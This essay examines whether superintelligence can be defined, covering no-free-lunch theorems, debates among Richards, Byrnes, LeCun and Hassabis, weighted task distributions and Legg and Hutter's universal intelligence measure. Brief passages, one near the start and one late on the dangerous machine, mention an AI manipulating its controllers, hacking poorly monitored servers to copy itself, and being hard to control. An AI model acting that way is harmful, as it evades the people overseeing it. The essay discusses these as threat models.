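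Blake Richards works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University and the Mila research institute in Montreal. Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed him, summarised his views in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*. Richards pointed out that the set of all possible tasks, which the theorem covers, includes "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do, and that no proof covers just the tasks people might want done. He guessed that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of these but not at all of them. As evidence, he mentioned Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many different kinds of task. He read the data as showing that training within a domain still helped more than training across all domains.

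Richards used this guess to argue against runaway self-improvement. An AI that is good at programming might build one that is better at programming, but he saw no reason why the new one should also be better at protein folding or at manipulating the people who try to control it. This would be a serious obstacle if AI systems gained abilities one at a time. One reader of Trazzi's summary noted in response that language models already showed strong potential for both writing code and persuasion. Another thought a system might not need to manipulate anybody, because if it were good enough at programming, it could break into poorly monitored servers and run copies of itself there.

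Byrnes, in *Response to Blake Richards*, agrees that Richards doesn't misuse the theorem but disagrees with him about specialisation. Working out what kind of system would fold proteins, direct traffic or manufacture new materials, and then building it, seems to take quite similar skills in each case, even though the tasks themselves have little in common. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of the twentieth century, the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster, money to hire people and thirty years for each project. He says only "maybe" to whether von Neumann could build each of a leading protein-folding system, a robot traffic guard and a materials factory. An AI with the same ability, if asked to fold a protein, could download AlphaFold, or read the literature and invent something similar if AlphaFold didn't exist yet.

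This seems to me the right level at which to have the dispute, though it doesn't settle it.

A von Neumann who needed thirty years per project would be general but slow, and we can't tell from the example how much of his ability came from one shared skill. Byrnes's other example doesn't rely on a single genius. It is the whole human research enterprise, which produces new work in every field at once. Byrnes notes in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* that the theorem is fully compatible with an AI that does what this enterprise would do if everyone in it thought a thousand times faster. Richards might reply that this is a collection of specialists and not one system, but the difference may not matter to anyone worried about such an AI. Yudkowsky says in the MIRI reply that the practical consequences are the same for a hundred agents as for one, so long as the whole pursues goals coherently.

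### A dilemma about the word "general"

The most prominent recent critic is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which examines definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper argues that a definition covering everything computable is "not feasible", because no real system could meet it. It also argues that a definition covering only what humans can do, or only what is economically valuable, is "not internally consistent", because it isn't really about generality.

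Goldfeder and his co-authors put Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence in the infeasible group. Their inconsistent group includes a definition that requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, and one by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that requires the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

They give two reasons for calling universal definitions infeasible. The first is the no-free-lunch theorem, which they take to show that no single algorithm works best for every problem. That is correct, and it rules out a machine that is best at everything. But universal intelligence is a measure that scores every agent, and it doesn't require an agent to be best, or even good, at everything. It also weights simpler environments more heavily, whereas the theorem concerns a uniform average. The second reason is that a finite amount of energy, divided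 among infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but one procedure can serve infinitely many tasks, as when a child learns a method for addition that works on any sum.

The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "universal", which people don't usually do. A general store doesn't stock everything that anyone could sell, yet its name isn't a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to the complaint that this is only semantics by arguing that semantics matter when a word names the goal of an entire field, because researchers who believe that humans are general may adopt the too narrow aim of copying humans. That is a reasonable point about research strategy, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's definition, which doesn't contain the word "general". The goal they recommend, a system that can learn to exceed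 humans at any task humans can do, would come very close to satisfying his definition. They therefore reject the term AGI but not the possibility of the kind of machine that people who warn about superintelligence have in mind.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states the dilemma more formally. It argues that no notion of general learning is independent of a task distribution, and that once somebody fixes a distribution, the learning problem becomes well defined but "loses any claim to universality". Both statements are true, but losing universality matters very little, because a claim about a stated list of tasks can be true and important without being universal, as in the example of the landlord choosing a repairer. The paper goes too far when it adds that an algorithm that performs well on some tasks must perform poorly on the complementary ones. The algorithm must do worse than its rivals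 on those tasks on average, but the difference can be too small to notice, as the example of the million problems showed.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had already made the case publicly in December 2025, two months before the paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his podcast remarks and Hassabis's reply on X. LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are terrible at compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves.

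Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of no free lunch, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. But he said that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program if its memory is unlimited. He wrote that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

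The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply. A laptop with enough storage can also run any program, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. Being able to run a program also doesn't mean being able to find the right one from data. Even for running programs, speed matters a lot. Someone working with pencil and paper at one step per second would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps per second does in one second.

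Goldfeder and colleagues respond similarly. They deny that they have confused the two terms, and say that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

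This answers the argument about unlimited resources well, but Hassabis's distinction doesn't depend on that argument. An ability can be broad without extending to everything, and the invention of chess and aeroplanes is evidence that human ability is broad in this sense. It isn't evidence that humans play chess well, so Hassabis can be right about breadth even if LeCun is right about chess.

The chess example also makes superintelligence look more possible, at least in domains that resemble chess, though LeCun and his co-authors don't draw this conclusion. They describe Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, as not objectively good at the game, and note that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. If the best human is still far below what a machine can do after people have studied chess for centuries, human performance is probably far from the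 limit in some other domains as well. LeCun blames limits on memory and search speed, which engineers can increase in machines.

### Counting the functions

The claim about a tiny sliver rests on a count, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a clinic's form has ten yes-or-no questions, and a rule uses the answers to decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the form. A rule must give a yes or a no for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

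Nearly all of these rules lack any pattern. The rule "Refer anyone who answers yes to at least five questions" has a short description, but a typical rule has none much shorter than the full list of 1,024 verdicts. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits or less, so in any given language, fewer than one rule in 2²³, or about eight million, has a description that short. Under a typical rule, changing the answer to one question would change the verdict about half the time, with no pattern to when it did.

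A person could still write out any one of these rules on a sheet of paper. But with a hundred questions, the list of verdicts for a single rule would have about 10³⁰ entries, more than all the world's computers could store. A memory of *B* bits has at most 2^*B* states, so it can represent at most 2^*B* different rules, out of 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that humans can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.

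The same is true of every physical machine, including any superintelligence. Humans, laptops and superintelligences all score practically zero on this count, so it can't rule out that one is better than another. Failing at a patternless function is also an odd limitation, because a cleverer learner couldn't expect to do better. Even after seeing 1,000 of the 1,024 verdicts, a learner can only guess the other 24. People sometimes care about such tasks, for example when they have forgotten a random password, but everyone who lacks the password is in the same position.

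A blind spot matters if it keeps people from finding a useful pattern that something else could find. Such blind spots surely exist. People can't navigate by echolocation as bats do, and a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key even though a short program produced it. We can't tell from the count how many useful patterns people miss, because almost everything counted has no pattern. If they miss many, a machine that could find them would have more room to surpass humans, so this part of the case against human generality isn't evidence against superintelligence either.

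### What survives

Still, no system can be best at every task, as with the two games of heads or tails. Any fixed method of prediction even fails completely at some task where another method succeeds. Take a program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. A reader's comment on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes how to construct a sequence that defeats it, by making each digit the one that the program rates as less likely. The program is then wrong every time, while a second program that contains a copy of the first and predicts the opposite is right every time.

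Unlike a function made by rolling dice, this sequence could come up in practice, because an opponent who knew exactly how a system made its predictions could produce it, even if the system were a superintelligence. The system could protect itself by choosing at random, but would then be right only half the time.

The need for an inductive bias also remains, both for the learner and for whatever produced it. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to show why evolution by trial and error, starting from nothing, can't fully explain the bias humans have. In the model, each creature in an infinite population has genes that make it compute some function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. On the fourth day a new number arrives.

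If every function was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 returns the new number correctly, the same as by chance. The result is different if some functions were more common than others. Ebtekar and his co-authors suggest that an uneven start is realistic, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, and simple circuits compute some functions much more readily than others. Returning a number unchanged is one of the easy functions, so creatures that do it would be common from the start, and most of those left after three days might well survive the fourth.

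## Can superintelligence be defined over the tasks the real world sets?

In the no-free-lunch theorems, all algorithms tie on average because every function counts equally. A definition of superintelligence can avoid the tie by weighting tasks by how often they arise in the real world, or by how much people care about them, and comparing the machine with people on the weighted tasks.

Let P be a task distribution that gives each task *t* a weight P(*t*). Each system's score is its average over the tasks, weighted by P, as in the example of the landlord's repairers. A machine is superintelligent relative to P if its score is far above the human score.

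A machine can have a high average score and still fail many tasks. One that scores 1 on 80% of the weight and 0 on the rest averages 0.8, which beats a human who scores 0.6 on everything, but it doesn't exceed the human in "virtually all" domains, as Bostrom requires. To match his wording, one can also require the machine to beat people by a set margin on tasks that make up at least, say, 95% of the weight under P. *The Relativity of AGI* uses both an average and a score that the system must reach on all but a small share of the weight. It also limits computing power, memory, data and time, which rules out machines too slow to be useful.

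A definition of superintelligence must also specify which humans the machine has to beat. *The Relativity of AGI* objects that "human-level" names no fixed standard, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. That is a good reason to state the baseline, which isn't hard to do. It could be the best specialist in each field, working with the tools of a given year.

### The three boxes with unequal weights

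In the example of the three boxes, every rule for guessing what is in C was right on four of the eight fillings. Now suppose that 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4, and the other six fillings each have probability 1/12. The rule "guess that C matches B" is right on 000, 011, 100 and 111, so it succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3. The opposite rule succeeds with probability 1/3, and always guessing that C holds a coin succeeds with probability 1/2.

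No rule can beat 2/3 here. When A and B are alike, C matches them three times out of four. When they differ, C is equally likely to be full or empty, so the player can only guess.

These weights arise naturally if someone decides what goes in each box by tossing the same bent coin, whose chance *θ* of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The probability of three heads is then the average of *θ*³ over those values, which is 1/4. The probability of two heads followed by a tail is the average of *θ*²(1 − *θ*), which is 1/12. The contents of A and B now give information about C, because they give information about how the coin is bent.

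These weights help with prediction but not with search. Fillings with the same number of coins still have equal weights, so by Igel and Toussaint's condition a searcher takes equally long, on average, to find a coin whatever order it opens the boxes in. For some orders to be faster, the weights would have to be uneven in a different way, such as by making coins more likely in A than in C.

### From a fixed guess to a human

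In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky ranks ways to predict coin flips from least to most general. The least general predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, no other predictor can do better, but this one never learns anything.

Next comes Laplace's rule of succession, which rests on the same assumption as the bent coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

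(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. Yudkowsky estimates that if the true chance of heads is 0.73, the rule's probability for heads will probably be around 3/4 within the first dozen flips and around 0.73 after a couple of hundred. The rule could learn a chance of 0.07 just as well.

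A human can also notice a pattern in the order of the flips. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the probability of heads under Laplace's rule approaches 1/3 for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the human. It predicts using a mixture of all programs that gives shorter ones more weight, and no computer can run it.

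The table shows how often three of these predictors would be right in the long run if they had to call each flip.

| Predictor | Heads 73% of the time | Heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess of 0.73 | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Attentive human | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |

Each predictor does at least as well as the one above it in every column, so no weighting of these four kinds of sequence can reverse the predictors' order. The broader predictors do only slightly worse at the start, while they learn what the fixed guess already assumes.

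The ranking could change with other sequences. If someone repeated the pattern just long enough to convince a human and then broke it, the human would do worse than Laplace's rule on the next few flips. Yudkowsky claims only that the ranking holds for environments "of the sort that the real world is liable to generate".

He also uses the coin to distinguish a starting preference from a permanent limit. Suppose a predictor follows Laplace's rule but begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73/100, the same as the fixed guess. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the prediction will fall to about 0.13 after a thousand flips and keep moving towards 0.07. A system shaped by one set of tasks can therefore do well on another if new evidence can change its bias in this way.

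### Definitions that already restrict the tasks

Several definitions of intelligence already use a limited or weighted list of tasks. The AI researcher Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, meant to be closer than Legg and Hutter's to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems. As restated in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the formula is

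Π(*a*) = Σ ν(*μ*) · γ(*g*, *μ*) · τ(*g*, *μ*, *T*) · V(*a*, *μ*, *g*, *T*),

where the sum runs over environments *μ*, goals *g* and periods of time *T*. The weight ν says how much an environment counts, and γ says how much a goal counts in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for the goal and 0 if it isn't. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that period. In a kitchen, for example, making tea would have a high weight and juggling knives a low one, and it would make sense to judge the tea after ten minutes but not after one second. The first three factors together do the work of P(*t*), and V is the score. Goertzel leaves the weights open, so the formula gives no ranking until somebody chooses them.

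A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides achievement by the resources used. This penalises a system that succeeds only by using vast computing power, but it can also rank a worse system above a better one. A machine that scores 0.9 on a task using 100 units of resources gets 0.009, while one that scores 0.5 using 10 units gets 0.05. Dividing by resources may be a sensible way to compare products, but Bostrom's definition concerns performance, and the first machine performs better.

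Goertzel measures breadth separately, by the entropy of an agent's achievements, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. Suppose four tasks have equal weight and take the same resources to perform. An agent that succeeds at only one of them has a breadth of 0 bits, and an agent equally good at all four has 2 bits. An agent equally bad at all four also has 2 bits, as long as it achieves something, so breadth means little without a high score.

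Chollet gave his own definition in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, two years after arguing that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. The scope limits the tasks, as P does, but he scores how efficiently the system learns them. Suppose one program reaches master level at chess after a thousand practice games, and another that started with the same knowledge needs ten million. The first is more intelligent by this measure, even though the two may now play equally well.

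ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests based on Chollet's ideas, adopts his definition and argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" it with unlimited training data. This is a fair criticism of tests meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. But a machine that learned slowly, from more data than any person could read in a lifetime, would still outperform people at whatever it had learned. To judge the effects of such a machine, we need to know its final skill as well as its learning speed.

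OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One could turn this into a task distribution by weighting each job by what people pay for it. Looking after children would then count only when someone is paid to do it. The definition is less demanding than Bostrom's, since "most" could mean 51%.

The system that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend must be able to learn human tasks and any tasks outside the human domain that have "utility", a condition meant to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. They say they have not yet defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions and leave the choice to others, so their definition, like Bostrom's "domains of interest", does not settle which tasks count. They criticise OpenAI's definition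 because a tester would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks. They propose measuring how fast a system learns new tasks instead, but a tester would still have to choose which new tasks to set.

### Can a restricted ability be general?

One limited ability can be more general than another, even though Goldfeder and colleagues would call general intelligence relative to P a contradiction in terms. For example, Laplace's rule does well wherever the fixed guess does, and in many places where the fixed guess fails, so it is more general even though it misses a simple repeating pattern.

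Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept comparisons of this kind, though they reject any single scale of intelligence. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

The objection does expose a loophole, though. If P puts all its weight on chess, then a chess program is superintelligent relative to P. *The Relativity of AGI* uses similarly extreme distributions to prove that generality depends on the task distribution, putting all the weight first on a task the system does well and then on one it does badly. So "superintelligent relative to P" is an interesting description only if P covers a wide range of tasks. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" implies such a range, and anyone who calls a system superintelligent without naming a P should have a similarly broad one in mind.

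### Learning which tasks to expect

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that we can't use past tasks alone to predict which tasks the world will set next, a result they call meta-no-free-lunch. Suppose a learner will face *N* prediction problems, one after another. Each is a function from *n* inputs to *k* outputs, and the learner sees the whole function once the problem is over. There are *k*^*n* possible functions. After *m* problems, *k*^((*N*−*m*)*n*) continuations are consistent with everything seen so far, and any given function comes next in *k*^((*N*−*m*−1)*n*) of them. If all continuations count equally, every function has the same chance of coming next, one in *k*^*n*.

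The proof reuses the count for a single function by treating the list of problems as one big function. Each possible function gets a number, and the big function maps a problem's place in the list to the number of the function found there. The past problems are then the training set, and the next problem is an unseen input.

Suppose somebody refills the three boxes every day, and for nine days running all three contain coins. There are eight ways to fill them on the tenth day. If every ten-day history is equally likely, each of the eight still has a chance of 1/8, so the player has learned nothing about the tenth day from the first nine.

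Some bias must therefore come before the evidence. The philosopher David Hume raised a version of this problem in the eighteenth century. We expect the future to resemble the past because it has done so before, but that reasoning assumes the past is a guide to the future. In the paper on meta-induction, Wolpert states the problem in terms of priors, the weights given to possibilities before any data arrive. Loosely speaking, for any two methods of induction, each generalises better than the other under equally many priors. This applies even to keeping whichever scientific theory best predicts new experiments, which Wolpert describes as the scientific counterpart of cross-validation.

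The philosopher Gerhard Schurz claims to have solved Hume's problem with meta-induction, which relies on the available methods of prediction according to their past success. Ebtekar and his co-authors use a related method whose guarantee is easy to prove. Suppose two weather forecasters each assign a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and a third person uses the average of the two. Whatever the weather, the average gives the actual sequence at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it. In practice, the third person starts by trusting both equally and each day shifts trust towards whichever forecaster has predicted better. The factor of one half applies to the whole sequence, so over a year the loss per day is tiny.

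This guarantee requires no assumption about the weather. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it only compares the third person with the two forecasters, who may both be useless. Wolpert accepts such guarantees as free lunches that come from correlations between the errors of different methods, but denies that they justify induction as scientists practise it. For example, scientists rarely switch theories, whereas the methods with these guarantees can change their choice after every new observation.

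Ebtekar and colleagues take from Schurz the idea that a learner should compare itself only with methods it could use. A program with next year's football results written into it would predict them perfectly, but nobody can write that program now, so a learner shouldn't be faulted for doing worse. They prove that a learner with unlimited computing power, a preference for short programs and access to everything we know would do nearly as well as any rival whose code contained no further information about the data. This standard is more reasonable than requiring a method to win everywhere, but the learner still relies on a bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows any learner must.

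Wolpert also disputes the weights that Schurz favours, which, like those for the bent coin, treat every frequency of ones and zeros as equally likely. Wolpert says that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict them. For example, 100 gas molecules can each be in the left or right half of a container. If every number on the left from 0 to 100 were equally likely, all 100 would be on the left about 1% of the time. In a real gas, the chance is one in 2¹⁰⁰. The weights that suit a bent coin are wrong for a gas, which is a good reason not to use one simple prior for everything. But this is a disagreement about what the world is like, and evidence can bear on it once people share some assumptions.

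It still makes sense to call a machine superintelligent relative to P. A machine that outperforms people on the tasks that actually arise does so whether or not anyone could have proved beforehand which tasks those would be. The problem of induction concerns how we could know that it will keep outperforming them. A company that buys the machine because of its test scores has to assume that future tasks will resemble the test, but a hospital makes the same assumption when it hires a surgeon because of her record.

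Anyone who makes a claim about superintelligence can state P as an assumption, which others can dispute. The claim is then relative to P, much as Sterkenburg and Grünwald justify a learning algorithm relative to the model its user supplies.

### When the tasks change

Capable machines would also change the mix of real-world tasks. If machines learn to do bookkeeping and translation better and more cheaply than people, the price of both falls, and a larger share of what people pay for work goes to jobs that machines still do badly. Machines that outperform humans at most of the economically valuable work that existed before this change, as OpenAI's definition requires, could then do so at less than half of the work that exists after it, without having become worse at anything. A change can also favour machines, as when a warehouse owner rearranges the shelves to suit robots.

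*The Relativity of AGI* proves a theorem about changes in P, whatever their cause, and concludes that general ability is fragile. In the paper, a general system must reach a certain score on tasks that carry all but a share *δ* of P's weight. The theorem assumes that the system falls short of this score on at least one task, which may be so rare that P gives it no weight. If a share *η* of the weight moves from the other tasks to that one, and *η* is greater than *δ*, the system no longer meets the requirement.

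The proof is sound, but the paper's further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in P are enough doesn't follow when *δ* is fixed. Suppose the requirement tolerates failure on tasks carrying up to 5% of the weight. A system that fails on none of them will still pass after 4% of the weight moves to a task it can't do, while a system that already fails on 4% will still pass only if the shift is no more than about 1%. A small change in P can therefore make a system fail the requirement only if the system was already close to the limit.

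A large lead in the average score is even harder to overturn. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a machine leads people by 0.3. Even if weight moves only to tasks where the machine scores 0 and people score 1, about 23% of the total weight has to move before the lead disappears.

Over several decades, a change that large is quite possible. One remedy is to put a date on P and say, for example, that a machine is superintelligent relative to the work people did in 2026. The claim then stays true or false however the economy changes, though it becomes less relevant with time. Another remedy is to include learning new jobs among the tasks, because a machine that picks up unfamiliar work faster than people can keep its lead when the list changes. Chollet and LeCun therefore have a good reason to emphasise learning, even if it shouldn't be the only criterion.

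If the weights can change without limit, a system's average can fall as low as its score on its worst task, as *The Relativity of AGI* also proves. By the same reasoning, one system keeps its lead over another under every change in the weights only if it dominates the other.

### Arbitrary weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any choice of weights is arbitrary applies to P as well. Even deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. For example, finding objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this ability belongs in the same measure as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would ignore a large part of human thought, and including it would mean choosing its weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see no natural way to weigh accumulated knowledge against the ability to reason about something new.

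Equal weights don't avoid the problem. On a finite list, how much each field counts depends on how one divides the tasks, since medicine counts for forty times as much if it appears as forty specialties instead of one entry. On an infinite list, equal weights aren't possible. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that some environments must therefore weigh more than others, and they give more weight to simpler ones.

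How much the arbitrariness matters depends on the scores. Suppose two machines and a human try three tasks.

| | Translation | Tax advice | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Human | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Machine B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Machine A leads the human by 0.3 on translation and tax advice, and trails by 0.3 on cooking. If cooking has a weight of *w*, machine A's average lead is 0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w*, or 0.3(1 − 2*w*), so it is ahead only if *w* is less than half. Two people who give cooking a tenth and a third of the weight will still agree that machine A is ahead, but a restaurant owner who cares almost only about cooking will rank the human higher.

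Machine B dominates the human, so it wins under any weights. Its lead also doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled. Suppose a different judge marks cooking more extremely, giving machine A 0.1, the human 0.9 and machine B 0.95. Machine A now beats the human only if cooking weighs less than about 27%, even though the cooking is the same, while machine B still wins under any weights.

People who talk about superintelligence usually imagine something like machine B, which is better than humans at science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and almost anything else they can think of. If such a machine existed, nobody would have to agree on how to weight the tasks to see that it was more capable than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection therefore doesn't undermine the core of the ordinary idea of superintelligence.

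But dominance alone doesn't satisfy Bostrom's requirement that the machine "greatly" exceed human performance. With the original marks, machine B's average lead is 0.3 if cooking has no weight and 0.05 if cooking has all the weight. The lead is large under every choice of weights only if it is large on every task.

Strict dominance is also a very demanding standard, and it gets harder to meet as the list of tasks grows. If cooking is split into two hundred separate dishes, somebody will probably beat machine B at one of them. Over all computable environments, no agent dominates all the others. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few failures, and the earlier example of a machine with a 20-point lead in most domains follows a general rule. If a machine leads by at least *d* on most tasks and trails by at most *e* on the rest, it has the higher weighted average whenever those exceptions carry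 less than *d*/(*d* + *e*) of the total weight.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't expect machines to come even this close to dominance. They think it much more likely that AI will combine superhuman strengths with weaknesses that look strange to us, and that people will keep some advantages as long as human minds are built differently from machines. Whether this prediction about scores on real tasks is right depends largely on how much those tasks have in common. It isn't a reason to think we can't define a machine that is ahead on nearly all of them.

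Other parts of the ordinary idea do need weights. Dominance ranks some systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are. If each of five successive machines dominates the one before, we can say that they are getting better, but not that the last step was twice as big as the first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs a single scale on its vertical axis. The graph could instead plot something more definite, such as how long each machine takes to finish a fixed set of jobs. The earlier problem of dating when an uneven machine catches up with humans also remains.

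A machine could also be dangerous without being better than people at every task. Suppose one was far better than any human at breaking into computers, making money and persuading people, but couldn't cook or comfort a child. Whether it ranked above or below humans would depend on how the tasks were weighted, but its weaknesses would do little to make it easier to control.

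## How does the universal intelligence measure rank agents across all computable environments?

Defining superintelligence over real-world tasks requires someone to choose and weight the tasks. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every task a computer could set and using a formula to determine the weights. They started with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence*, they express each part of that definition mathematically and derive a single score for any agent, including a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

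### Actions, observations and rewards

The measure treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is both coins, worth a dollar, if the guess is right and nothing otherwise.

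With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads come up a quarter of the time each, so the best agent always guesses 1. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head 32%, so the best guess is 2. An agent doesn't know beforehand which pair is in play, but if it counts heads and adjusts its guess, it will do well with either pair after some early mistakes.

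The measure gives agents their goals through rewards instead of instructions, just as a trainer rewards a dog for the right behaviour because the dog can't understand a goal explained in words. The same method works for any machine that can register a reward. The rewards come from the environment, so the goal is part of it, and chess played to win, for example, is a different environment from chess played to lose.

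The ranking of two agents can depend on how long they play. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second takes the lead after round 640. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but someone has to choose the percentage. At 5%, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, which is too short for some tasks.

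Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had already found a way round this choice. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's score in an environment is then its expected total reward,

V(*a*, *μ*) = E(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where *a* is the agent, *μ* is the environment, *r*₁ is the reward in the first round, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do.

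The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay out a dollar per round forever. We could fix this by paying 1/2 for a right guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 then has a V of 1/2, and one that always guesses 2 has a V of 1/4. This version gives a learner very little time, because half the money is at stake in the first round. The measure also includes a version that pays 1/1,000 for each right guess over 1,000 rounds, in which a learner would collect nearly as much as someone who knew about the coins from the start.

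### Weights from program length

The measure covers every environment that respects the cap and whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments can involve chance. Tosses of a fair coin qualify because a very short program can calculate that heads and tails each have probability 1/2, even though no program can predict the tosses. Most environments outside this class have no finite description and little structure that an agent could learn. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics requires a process whose probabilities a computer cannot calculate.

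Legg and Hutter weight the environments by Kolmogorov complexity, which for any object *x* is

K(*x*) = min { length of *p* : U(*p*) = *x* }.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes the reference machine U produce *x*. The choice of U is arbitrary, and it can affect the ranking of agents. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program that produces it can be much shorter than one that contains the full record.

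An environment with complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits weighs 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits weighs 1/1,048,576, so the first weighs 1,024 times as much as the second. The weight equals the chance of producing the shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The full formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(*a*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) · V(*a*, *μ*),

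where the sum runs over all the environments in the class. It works like the landlord's weighted average of repair jobs, except that the weights add up to at most 1 instead of exactly 1. Small differences in simple environments matter a great deal. A lead of a thousandth of a point in the 10-bit environment counts for slightly more than the gap between a perfect score and zero in the 20-bit one.

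The measure favours simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits those numbers and gives 58.

An intelligent choice can still have a bad outcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By round 13, any intelligent player says yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. But a program for the game with the gun must include an extra rule and the round in which it applies, so it is longer than a program for the game without the gun, and the measure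 gives it less weight. Saying yes therefore has the better weighted average.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the weights as likelihoods and the score as an agent's expected performance. This interpretation assumes that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, which no one has established by counting environments.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

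In some environments the agent only watches a sequence and predicts what comes next. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an ideal method for these. It gives every program a weight of 2^(−length). As the sequence unfolds, it discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and predicts each new digit according to the weight of the programs that remain.

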